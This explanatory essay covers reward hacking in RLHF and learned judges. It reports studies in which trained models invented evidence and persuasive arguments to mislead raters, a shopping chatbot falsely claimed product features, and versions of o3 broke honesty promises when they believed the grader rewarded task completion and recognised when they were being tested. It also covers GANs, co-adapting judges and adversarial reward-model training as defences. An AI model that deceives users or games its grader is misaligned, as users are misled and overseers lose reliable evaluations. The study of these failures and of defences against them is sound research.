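The model's actual accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong on 58.5% of questions, which is worse than tossing a coin. Raters used the full three minutes on both versions, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

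Both versions of the model invented evidence to support wrong answers. Before training, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the argument sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and cited convincing statistics. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters had to rely more on their tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for true correctness instead, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

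In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe a serious weakness in the reading experiments. They found that the training code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, which in about 87% of cases left too little information to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could not recognize a right answer. Training could therefore improve almost nothing except how persuasive the policy's arguments were, since the policy usually could not work out the right answer either.

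Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the other changes but again withheld part of the story, accuracy stayed close to chance. It still did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on the choice of model or prompt.

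Wen and colleagues responded that the limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The trained model's answers did fool more raters, but the reading experiments can't show that RLHF has this effect when the policy and the judge have the relevant facts.

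The programming result is more reliable because its reward came from running the programs. But the training code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, and with only ten raters, the increase in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

A later experiment used a situation in which people naturally lack information. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to advise simulated shoppers. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the shoppers had to rely on its descriptions. A shopper's utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on the price. When the chatbot was rewarded for the shoppers' immediate satisfaction, their ratings kept rising while their average utility fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy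 nothing. The chatbot had learned, for example, to claim that products had 8K resolution when they didn't.

Liang and colleagues then showed the raters a simulated outcome of each purchase before asking for a rating. The chatbot's description could not change whether the product had 8K resolution, so exaggeration no longer raised the ratings, and both satisfaction and utility rose. A language model simulated the shoppers and raters during training, but the new method also did better in a study with real users.

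In the reading and shopping experiments, training rewarded misleading answers because the judge could not check the facts. This difference from fooling images is dangerous because raters are more often unable to check answers as chatbots take on harder work. Developers can also lack the means to detect a problem. OpenAI's checks before it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users did not include a test for sycophancy.

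### A policy that reasons about its grader

The evolutionary search against AlexNet used no model of how the classifier worked, but a capable language model may reason about what its grader is likely to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Such a model is hard to identify because it behaves as developers intend whenever the grader rewards what they intend.

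Højmark and colleagues got around this by changing the beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a coding task.

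The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through its reinforcement learning, without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% if they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model had become more sensitive to what the grader rewarded during training.

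Neither copy received a reward for changing its behaviour. After researchers patched CLIP, finding new fooling images required another search by trial and error, but the late version of o3 adjusted after training on a *description* of the grader. A model like this could also do well on every test and then behave differently where it expected no grading. Fooling images have no equivalent of this, which makes the problem more dangerous in language models.

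However, reasoning about a grader need not lead to exploiting it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied the same o3 training run. The model's written reasoning increasingly referred to grading and oversight, even in a task where the reasoning did not get longer. In safety tests, the share of cases in which it recognized that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Yet the observed rate of successful reward hacking during training stayed very low. Højmark and colleagues also cite signs of grader awareness in Anthropic's models, some visible only in internal activations.

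A policy can also exploit its judge without understanding that it is doing so. As the Old Bailey prosecutor models trained, Wei and colleagues asked them whether claims the models had fabricated were true. The models became worse at recognizing the fabrications, even outside the role of prosecutor, so at least some of the false claims were probably mistakes rather than deliberate lies. In this respect, the models were more like blind evolution than like a model that plans around its grader.

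### Maxwell's objection

In a 2017 comment, Sören Mind considers an AI that maximizes a neural network's estimate of what people value, and calls this the standard problem of adversarial examples. In *The Goodhart Game* (2019), John Maxwell replies to this kind of argument that the analogy with adversarial examples is only an "intuition pump". An adversary looks for an input that the AI handles badly, whereas in Goodhart's law the AI itself picks an input to maximize something, and may or may not pick a bad one. According to Maxwell, the two cases have little in common except that models make errors and that both adversaries and optimizers tend to leave the region where a model works well.

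He also thinks that robustness to adversaries is too demanding a goal. Suppose one model is 99% accurate, another is 99.9% accurate, and their errors are independent. An attacker with access to both can look for inputs on which they disagree. Only the weaker model is wrong on 0.999% of inputs, and only the stronger model is wrong on 0.099%, so about 10 out of 11 disagreements are successful attacks on the weaker model. Any model that makes errors is vulnerable to a better one in this way, so full robustness would require perfect accuracy.

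A commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that by this reasoning a close-up of the sun that a detector labels "cat" would be an adversarial example, even though it is far from any image an attacker would likely start from. Maxwell accepted this, because he considers an input adversarial if someone deliberately found it to make a model err.

As an alternative, Maxwell proposes a benchmark for optimization itself. A program receives labelled examples of a hidden function and must guess where the function is highest. Its score is its regret, which is the function's maximum minus the function's value at the guessed point.

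Several additions bring the game closer to reality. Most inputs have negative values, as most random actions by a powerful system would, and the program may abstain for a value of 0. Some labels are wrong. The program may have to choose within a region that contains few or no labelled examples, because a real system can't just repeat the best action in its data when circumstances change. It might also be able to query the true function a few times, like an assistant that asks its user a question. The true function could come from a computer or from people, such as their ratings of how much a picture looks like a cat. Maxwell wants programs that choose an input with a negative value well under 0.1% of the time.

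In this framework, an ordinary adversarial example is a game that permits only two inputs, both picked by someone who has inspected the program's model. Maxwell considers this case artificial because such games rarely arise naturally.

Gao and colleagues' later experiments on chatbots have a similar form, with the gold reward model as the hidden function and the proxy as the program's estimate. But their search had no option to abstain, and they measured how the gold score changed rather than how far it was from the best possible score.

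### What optimization adds to ordinary error

Maxwell is right that a search that maximizes a score does not specifically target mistakes. It will return a real lion if the lion scores high enough, whereas an attacker would discard the lion and keep looking. But the search that produced the fooling images also only maximized a score, so those images are examples of the process Maxwell describes, not of the attack he contrasts it with.

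Calling what these cases share "ordinary error" also leaves out the effect of selection. A judge's error rate is usually measured on typical inputs, but a search for the highest-scoring input tends to select one that the judge has overrated.

Distributional shift also changes when a search is involved. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its images will differ for reasons unrelated to a classifier's errors, whereas a search shifts the inputs towards whatever the judge overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) compares the problem to selective inference, which deals with results that analysts chose to examine because they looked promising in the same data.

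An independent check can correct for the selection. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, an early account of the four Goodhart mechanisms, recommends selecting with one proxy and estimating the winner's true value with another whose errors are independent. A second judge with independent errors would not, on average, overrate the top answer. In practice, though, judges trained on similar data often share errors.

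Maxwell's attacker needs a more accurate model to find a weaker model's mistakes. An optimizer can reach them using only the weaker model's scores, so developers have to worry about these mistakes even if there is no attacker.

The objection is still partly right, because the existence of an input that fools a judge does not show that a particular search will find it, or that it will outscore the good answers the search also finds. A reward model may give high scores to some gibberish and still be useful for choosing among 16 ordinary responses. For the same reason, a test in which an attacker picks the worst input may poorly predict what happens in training. Maxwell's regret score would instead measure the loss from the answer the optimizer chooses.

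## Can training the judge alongside the generator prevent exploitation?

In most of these experiments, the judge stayed fixed while a search optimized against it, so an error that raised the score kept raising it. In *co-adaptation*, developers keep updating the judge on the generator's current outputs, which corrects such errors soon after the generator starts to exploit them. This has kept training stable where a frozen judge failed within a few hundred steps. But it works mainly by rewarding resemblance to good examples, which someone has to supply, and training can still collapse if the generator's objective is badly chosen.

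### Retraining a classifier on its own fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried a slow version of this in 2014. After each search, they put the fooling images into an extra class, trained a new network on the enlarged data set and searched again. The extra class let the classifier label an image as belonging to none of the original classes.

For the digit classifier, the first round added 6,000 fooling images to the training set, about as many as there were examples of each digit, and every later round added 1,000 more. By the fifteenth network, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but evolution still found new ones.

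Retraining worked better for AlexNet, but only after Nguyen and colleagues made the extra class of fooling images about seven times as large as an ordinary class. One round then cut the network's median confidence in evolved CPPN images from 88.1% to 11.7%. When shown 70 recognizable CPPN images that people had bred on PicBreeder, the retrained network put 45 of them (64%) in the fooling class. So it had partly learned to detect CPPN images, whether or not they showed anything recognizable. That makes a CPPN search harder, but it would probably do little against gradient ascent on the pixels. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that retraining helped the digit classifier less because CPPN images are harder to distinguish from handwritten digits than from photographs.

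Each round ran a complete search against a fixed judge before updating it. The obvious improvement is to update the judge after each small change to the generator.

### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced a method that does this. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ looks at an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two to counterfeiters and police. Both networks train on the same quantity, which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator tries to lower:

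$$\min_G \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator recognizes real images, and the second is high when it recognizes generated ones. Training alternates between the two networks, with one update each in the experiments.

The best discriminator for a given generator follows from a short calculation. Let $p_g$ be the distribution of the generator's images. An image $x$ contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x) \log D + p_g(x) \log(1-D)$ to the total. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives

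$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Against this ideal discriminator, the generator does best when its output distribution exactly matches that of the training data ($p_g = p_{\text{data}}$). The discriminator then outputs ½ for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that training reaches this point if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator is ideal at every step and the updates to $p_g$ are small enough. Real training does not fully meet any of these conditions.

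The formula doesn't define a score for images that neither the data nor the generator produces, because both probabilities are zero. Fooling images are of this kind. Unlike an ordinary classifier, a discriminator trains on such images as soon as the generator starts to produce them, and its ideal score for an image unlike any real one is 0.

### Why the score falls where the generator piles up

Rearranging the formula shows what the discriminator measures:

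$$\log \frac{D^*(x)}{1 - D^*(x)} = \log \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}$$

The score depends on how common an image is in the training data *relative* to how common it is among the generator's outputs. Suppose that lions at sunset make up 1% of the training photographs:

| Share of the generator's outputs | Ideal score $D^*$ | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.91 | +2.3 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | −2.3 |
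| 50% | 0.02 | −3.9 |

If half of the generator's pictures are lions at sunset, each one scores badly, even if it is a good picture. AlexNet's confidence that a picture shows a lion doesn't depend on how many similar pictures the search has already made.

This protection disappears if developers freeze the discriminator. A discriminator frozen when the share was 0.1% would keep giving these pictures 0.91, however many the generator made. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), Metz, Poole and colleagues point out that the best generator for any fixed discriminator produces only the image with the highest score. Each generator update in ordinary GAN training is a small step towards this collapse, which the next discriminator updates have to counteract. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned against training the generator too much between discriminator updates.

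Training the two networks together can also fail to converge. Metz and colleagues trained a small GAN on points that formed eight clusters in a ring. The generator produced one cluster at a time and switched to another once the discriminator learned to reject the current one. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains this by the order of moves. The generator has to match the data if the discriminator responds to it, but if the generator moves second, it does best by producing only the point the discriminator scores highest. Updating both by gradient steps does not clearly favor either order. Generators rarely collapse to a single output in practice, but their outputs often lack variety, such as many images of the same dog from different angles.

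Metz and colleagues reduced the problem by looking ahead. Before each generator update, the program simulates several discriminator updates and accounts for how they would respond to the change, so a move that the discriminator would soon counter gains little. They tested this on images of three stacked handwritten digits, with 1,000 possible combinations. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the generator produced about 31 combinations without lookahead and 327 with ten steps of lookahead. With a discriminator half the generator's size, the figures were 628 and 817. The discriminator's size therefore mattered at least as much as the lookahead.

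### Frozen and co-adapting judges for a chatbot

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) reports the most direct test of co-adaptation in language models. The test involved distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", here GPT-5. The researchers had the teacher's written answers but not the probabilities behind them.

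The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added layer that outputs a score. For each prompt, it learns through the Bradley–Terry loss to score the teacher's answer above the student's. The student then trains by reinforcement learning to raise the scores of its answers. The discriminator is thus a reward model trained to always prefer the teacher's answers to the student's latest ones.

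For comparison, Chi and colleagues trained a student on the teacher's answers, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its outputs for two passes through the data. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward, so its training data included many of the student's answers but none from after reinforcement learning began. After about 300 steps, the student was hacking the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When the discriminator was instead updated alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

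The co-adapted students were also better chatbots. GPT-4o rated a student with 7 billion parameters 48.7 before distillation, 49.2 after training only on the teacher's answers, and 50.8 after co-adaptation. Chi and colleagues picked the checkpoints with the highest GPT-4o ratings among those with acceptable answer lengths, which may have raised the reported figures a little. But human raters also preferred the co-adapted students, which won more than half of their comparisons with the other versions and lost fewer than 30%, with few exceptions.

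The discriminator needed initial training on the student's and teacher's answers. Without that training, the same student scored 49.0, slightly less than with no discriminator.

### Forgotten failures

A co-adapting judge can forget. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the density ratio also describes the ideal score in this chatbot setting:

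$$r^*(x,y) = \log \frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\tau$ is the teacher's distribution of answers to prompt $x$, $q$ is the distribution of the student answers that the discriminator trains on, and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. If $q$ is the current student, the student's average score is, apart from $c(x)$, minus its KL divergence from the teacher. A small update that raises this score also moves the student towards the teacher, much as a KL penalty would. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, however, it requires only samples of the teacher's answers.

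But $q$ changes with every update. Ma and colleagues describe a student that gives correct answers, hallucinated answers and unhelpful refusals. If it suddenly switches from hallucinations to refusals, the discriminator gets almost no further training on hallucinations, and the student may later return to them.

One remedy is to keep a pool of recent comparisons between the teacher's and the student's answers and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still trains only on fresh answers. For example, the teacher might give answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. An ideal discriminator trained only on fresh answers would score A higher than B by log 16, or 2.77. If recent students gave each answer half of the time, the pool reduces the gap to 2.01. The student still learns to prefer A, but a sudden shift in its behavior has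 less effect on the reward.

The pool also biases the score. Once the student in this example matches the teacher, a discriminator trained only on fresh answers would score A and B equally. One that also trains on the old half-and-half answers would still score A 0.77 higher than B and push the student past its target. Ma and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for a less noisy reward, and their proof that this is worthwhile assumes the bias is small enough.

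The pool raised average ratings by 1.0 to 2.0 points over the method of Chi and colleagues, with two students and three language models as judges. The discriminator also became steadier. Without the pool, its accuracy at telling fresh student answers from the teacher's fell below chance six times in one run, compared with once with the pool. These gains are modest. The pool holds only 4,096 comparisons, which cover 16 of a run's roughly 750 steps, so it can't prevent the return of a failure from 100 steps earlier.

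### Co-adaptation can still collapse

Video generation provides a clear case in which updating the judge wasn't enough. After their frozen reward model had led to nearly still videos, Su and colleagues began retraining it on the generator's latest outputs, with up to ten updates for every generator update. In the simplest version, the generator tried to reach a fixed score of 0.9. The full method, CORE, changes the generator's objective as described below. The average in the table covers six VBench measures, including three that it leaves out:

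| Version | Step | Videos that move | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 68.06% | 67.91 | 96.35 | 81.38 |
| Co-adapting judge, fixed target | 300 | 89.67% | 63.75 | 95.59 | 83.60 |
| Co-adapting judge, fixed target | 400 | 77.78% | 65.60 | 96.59 | 82.67 |
| Co-adapting judge, fixed target | 750 | 19.44% | 62.10 | 97.50 | 73.42 |
| CORE | 600 | 86.72% | 64.40 | 92.89 | 84.05 |

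With the fixed target, the generator first made videos with more motion, then videos with almost none. The average of the six measures fell from 83.60 to 73.42. The loss of motion alone would have lowered it further, but the other five measures rose on balance.

Su and colleagues attributed the failure to the target score of 0.9. Their reward model could barely tell generated videos from real ones and gave both about 0.55. The generator therefore never reached the target, and the reward kept pushing it even when the model's scores gave no more useful guidance. CORE compares each generated video with a real video for the same prompt. This part of the reward stops pushing once the generated video scores as high as the real one, which was the case in 44% of the generator's steps. A second term, the kernel anchor, keeps the generated video's features close to those of the real one, and a third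 continues the generator's ordinary training on real videos.

The full method avoided the collapse, at least up to step 600, but it is less certain how much it improves the videos. In two more runs with the relative target and the kernel anchor, listed in an appendix, the six measures averaged about 81.0 and 81.4, no better than before training. Copying the motion of real videos also reduced subject consistency in the generated videos that moved.

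### Resemblance is not quality

A discriminator rewards whatever is more common in the reference data than in the generator's outputs. If a teacher flatters users in 30% of its answers and the student does so in 10%, an ideal discriminator scores flattery log 3, or about 1.1 points, higher than an answer that both give equally often. If both make the same false claim equally often, the discriminator does not penalize the student for it.

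Su and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. They argue that a discriminator trained only to separate real from generated videos can succeed by spotting artifacts that no viewer would notice, and then push the generator towards videos that look real but aren't good. They therefore gave the reward model a second task, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + e^{\ell(\hat{x}) - \ell(x^+)})\big] + 0.5\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + e^{\ell(x^-) - \ell(x^+)})\big]$$

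where $\ell$ is the score, $\hat{x}$ a generated video, $x^+$ a good real video and $x^-$ a poor real one, for example a shaky or motionless one. The first term teaches the model to score good real videos above generated ones. The second can't be satisfied by detecting generated videos, since both of its videos are real, so the model has to learn something about quality. It also remains useful when generated videos become hard to distinguish from real ones. But it reintroduces the need for people to say which videos are better.

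Even an ideal discriminator can't guide the generator beyond its examples, because its score becomes flat once the generator matches them. The largest student that Chi and colleagues trained scored 52.1 and its teacher scored 51.7, which is about as far as imitation could be expected to go. This limit matters little for a chatbot that imitates GPT-5, but it is a serious drawback when developers want answers better than any they can collect, which is a large part of the reason for optimizing against a learned judge.

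### Adding an adaptive check to a task reward

Developers can instead keep a reward for the task and use a second, changing signal to catch exploitation. Wu, Brade and colleagues did this in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) for a model that plays chords along with a live melody. The task reward came from networks that judge how well chords fit a melody. Trained on this reward alone, the model learned to repeat a few safe chords. The training already penalized playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but the model could avoid this by alternating between two chords. One musician complained that an earlier system of this kind "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

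Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that compares the model's chord sequences with those in real songs. It never hears the melody. Its contribution to the reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\log(1 - D(y))$$

where $y$ is the chord sequence. With an ideal discriminator this equals $\log(1 + p_{\text{data}}/p_g)$, so it shrinks towards zero for sequences that the model plays far too often. The two rewards cover for each other. Dull repetition fits the melody but looks unlike real songs, and a realistic progression that ignores the melody loses the task reward.

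They also had to keep the discriminator from learning too fast, since a policy that can never raise its score learns nothing from it. After a short initial phase, they updated the discriminator only when the average of $R_{\text{adv}}$ over the last three policy updates exceeded 1.0. When the discriminator can't distinguish the two sources, $R_{\text{adv}}$ is log 2, or about 0.69, so they updated it only when the policy was scoring above that level.

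In simulations, removing the discriminator left the harmony strong but made the chords less varied. Wu and colleagues found that a KL penalty alone did not prevent this. Twelve experienced musicians then played with the new system and two older ones. They rated the new system significantly higher than the earlier reinforcement-learning system for how fast it adapted and how much control they felt, but not for how well the harmony matched. This comparison isolates the discriminator's effect less well than the simulations do, because the earlier system had also trained on less data and without an added incentive for variety.

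Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use an adaptive check that needs no examples of good output. Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged. Every five training steps, a strong language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor. It can then add one written penalty, such as one for stacking several questions in one reply. A smaller model checks every response against the current list, and the policy's reward becomes

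$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply})$$

A penalty leaves the list once the policy no longer triggers it.

They trained a model with 35 billion parameters on two tasks that no program can grade, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. A separate benchmark for each task stood in for the true objective:

| Task and reward | Reward model's score, late in training | Benchmark, best checkpoint | Benchmark, late in training |
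|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the policy overoptimized in both tasks. About 60% of its replies to patients eventually began with "Okay", and nearly all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, it scored lower on the reward model but higher on the benchmarks. It even beat the best checkpoint from the run without penalties, so early stopping could not have achieved the same improvement. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, but a different grader, Kimi-K3, found a similar advantage late in training (4.05 with penalties, 3.59 without).

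Baldo and colleagues also tested whether a corrected reward model would make the penalties unnecessary. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which a response without any of the discovered habits beat one with at least one of them, and added these to the 30,000 original ones. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as before, at 78.6%. A new policy trained on it alone also overoptimized, mostly through different habits. The digit reader of 2014 had behaved in much the same way, since each retrained network had new weaknesses for the next search to find. (Developers can also search for a reward model's weaknesses before using it, which is a separate remedy.)

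A discriminator can detect a statistical oddity that nobody could describe, but it needs good examples for comparison. A penalty needs no examples, but a language model has to notice the habit and describe it, so a penalty could easily miss a convincing false claim.

Penalties also come late because a habit must appear in the policy's responses before anyone can penalize it. Dynalize requires it to appear in responses to at least two of the 16 prompts in a sample. Suppose a policy manipulates only the 2% of users who are vulnerable, as in the experiments of Williams and Carroll. Even if the language model detected every case, a sample would meet that requirement only about 4% of the time. On average, the policy would train for about 125 steps before the first penalty.

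## Would adversarially robust reward models prevent overoptimization?

Making a reward model more robust delays overoptimization but has not yet prevented it. In one experiment, a chatbot trained against a more robust reward model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps.

A reward model is adversarially robust if even a deliberate search can't find responses that the model badly overrates. *Adversarial training* aims for this by running such a search in advance and adding the responses it finds to the reward model's training data. Co-adaptation corrects errors only after the policy has started to exploit them.

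### The case for robustness

Overoptimization can happen only if the reward model overrates some responses. If developers could find and correct all of these errors before RLHF, the policy could raise its score only by writing better answers.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, applies this reasoning to AI alignment in general. Most alignment proposals use a "helper" model to train or check the main one, and they fail if the main model can exploit the helper. The essay rates training on a learned reward model as high risk, because the main model earns reward for exploiting the reward model's errors. It rates imitation of good examples as low to medium risk, because this gives the main model little incentive to exploit anything.

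Even incomplete robustness could help a great deal. Take the earlier example of a judge that scores every candidate correctly, except that one in 1,000 is nonsense with a very high score. Suppose adversarial training corrects 99% of these errors, so that only one candidate in 100,000 is overrated nonsense. The expected true value of the best-of-n winner changes as follows:

| n | Nonsense 1 in 1,000 | Nonsense 1 in 100,000 |
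|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The peak moves from about 130 candidates to about 6,500, and the winner's true value at the peak rises from 2.3 to 3.5. But a search through a million candidates still returns nonsense almost every time.

### An attacker trained to find errors

To find a reward model's errors automatically, a program has to recognize a bad response without asking people. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model for this. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacker policy by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target reward model likes and the second one dislikes. The attacker's reward is

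$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \quad \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

where $R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ is the second model's score, and $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to an ordinary chatbot's responses to prompt $x$. Responses below this threshold earn much less. In the experiments $\lambda$ was around 10, so the attacker gained most by finding responses that the second model considered terrible. Weighting the two scores equally made the attack far less successful.

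Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the target scored the attacker's response above an ordinary one but a separate judge preferred the ordinary one. They used four human annotators and two language models as judges:

| Target | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B | A weakness the attacker found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
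| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | Leaving out punctuation |

The human figures come from about 50 pairs each. The low figure of 24% may mean that Llama 405B was fooled as well.

For comparison, they ran ordinary reinforcement learning for three times the training length that gave the best results. When humans judged the responses, only 18–24% met the same standard of failure. In a similar test with a gold reward model, the overoptimized responses were often good apart from quirks such as too much formatting. This fits John Maxwell's point that an attacker can find inputs that ordinary optimization would not.

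Training on the attacker's responses still helped. Bukharin and colleagues kept about 1,000 responses on which the two reward models disagreed strongly. They paired each with an ordinary response that scored above average and labelled the ordinary one as better. They then trained a new reward model from scratch on these pairs and the original data. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding many more attack responses made the final chatbot worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

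With a gold reward model as the true objective, adversarial training raised the chatbot's best score only slightly but greatly reduced the later decline. In a second experiment, with other models as judges, the chatbot stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as in standard RLHF. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours instead of 224. The method is more useful to a developer who can't tell when a chatbot is at its best, because one who can tell could stop there and would gain little from the extra compute.

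Adv-RM also misses responses that both reward models overrate, because it searches for disagreement between them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If both models give a high score to the same convincing false claim, the attacker has no incentive to produce it. Disagreement predicted low quality in the attacker's responses (a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score) but was almost uncorrelated with the quality of ordinary ones (−0.05).

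### Robustness to one attack and not another

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested whether training against one attack also protects against others. It used reward models and two types of model that search engines use to find and rank text. Three of the attacks on reward models edited the worse of two responses until it outscored the better one, taking at most 512 steps. The edits were simple changes such as typos and swapped words, token swaps guided by the reward model's gradient, or plausible replacements suggested by another language model. A fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into the better response and succeeded if the score rose.

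They then trained reward models with 3 billion parameters against different attacks. One method, projected gradient descent (PGD), makes small changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the model, so it doesn't correspond to any actual text. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
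|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| All four | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against one attack gave only modest protection against most of the others, and combining the methods worked best overall. In the models that rank search results, sentence insertions succeeded more often when training against simple edits was stronger.

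Plausible swaps still succeeded 97% of the time against the combined defence, although they needed 83 steps on average instead of 49. These rates are high partly because Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 steps. They chose this generous limit because a weaker search can make a model look more robust than it is, as the weak pixel search did with AlexNet.

The combined defence also led to better chatbots. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B against ordinary and adversarially trained reward models and used Gemini 3 Flash to compare the resulting answers to 1,774 prompts. With a KL penalty of 0.01, the chatbot trained against the more robust reward model won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6%. With a penalty of 0.02, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. It also stayed closer to the reference model.

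These differences are small but statistically significant. However, they don't show that robustness prevents a collapse, because neither chatbot collapsed. Even the one trained on the ordinary reward model beat the original chatbot by 55.5% to 39.2% at the lower penalty.

### Several judges at once

Developers can also combine several reward models and lower the reward when they disagree. One common formula is

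$$r_{\text{ens}} = \bar{r} - \lambda s$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the scores and $s$ their standard deviation. With $\lambda = 1$, three scores of 3 give a reward of 3, while scores of 6, 3 and 0 give only about 0.55. A policy then gains little from a response that only one judge overrates. But if all three judges wrongly give a response a 6, it earns the full 6.

Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against the average of three classifiers, and the images exploited errors that all three shared. When the average confidence for an image reached 90%, each classifier must have been at least 70% confident, since the other two can't exceed 100%. So even the most cautious option, using the lowest of the three scores, would have given these images at least 70%.

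*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of reward models that support the same conclusion. Coste and colleagues found that cautious ensembles reduce reward hacking in Gao and colleagues' gold-model setting, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies still exploit features that every ensemble member overrates.

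Ono and colleagues also compared an ensemble of three reward models with a single larger one. They kept the total size similar, so each member of the ensemble was smaller. The table shows how often a stronger judge preferred the chatbot's answers to answers written by people. The last column is for their own method, SignCert-PO:

| Task and chatbot | Before RL | One reward model | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
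|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

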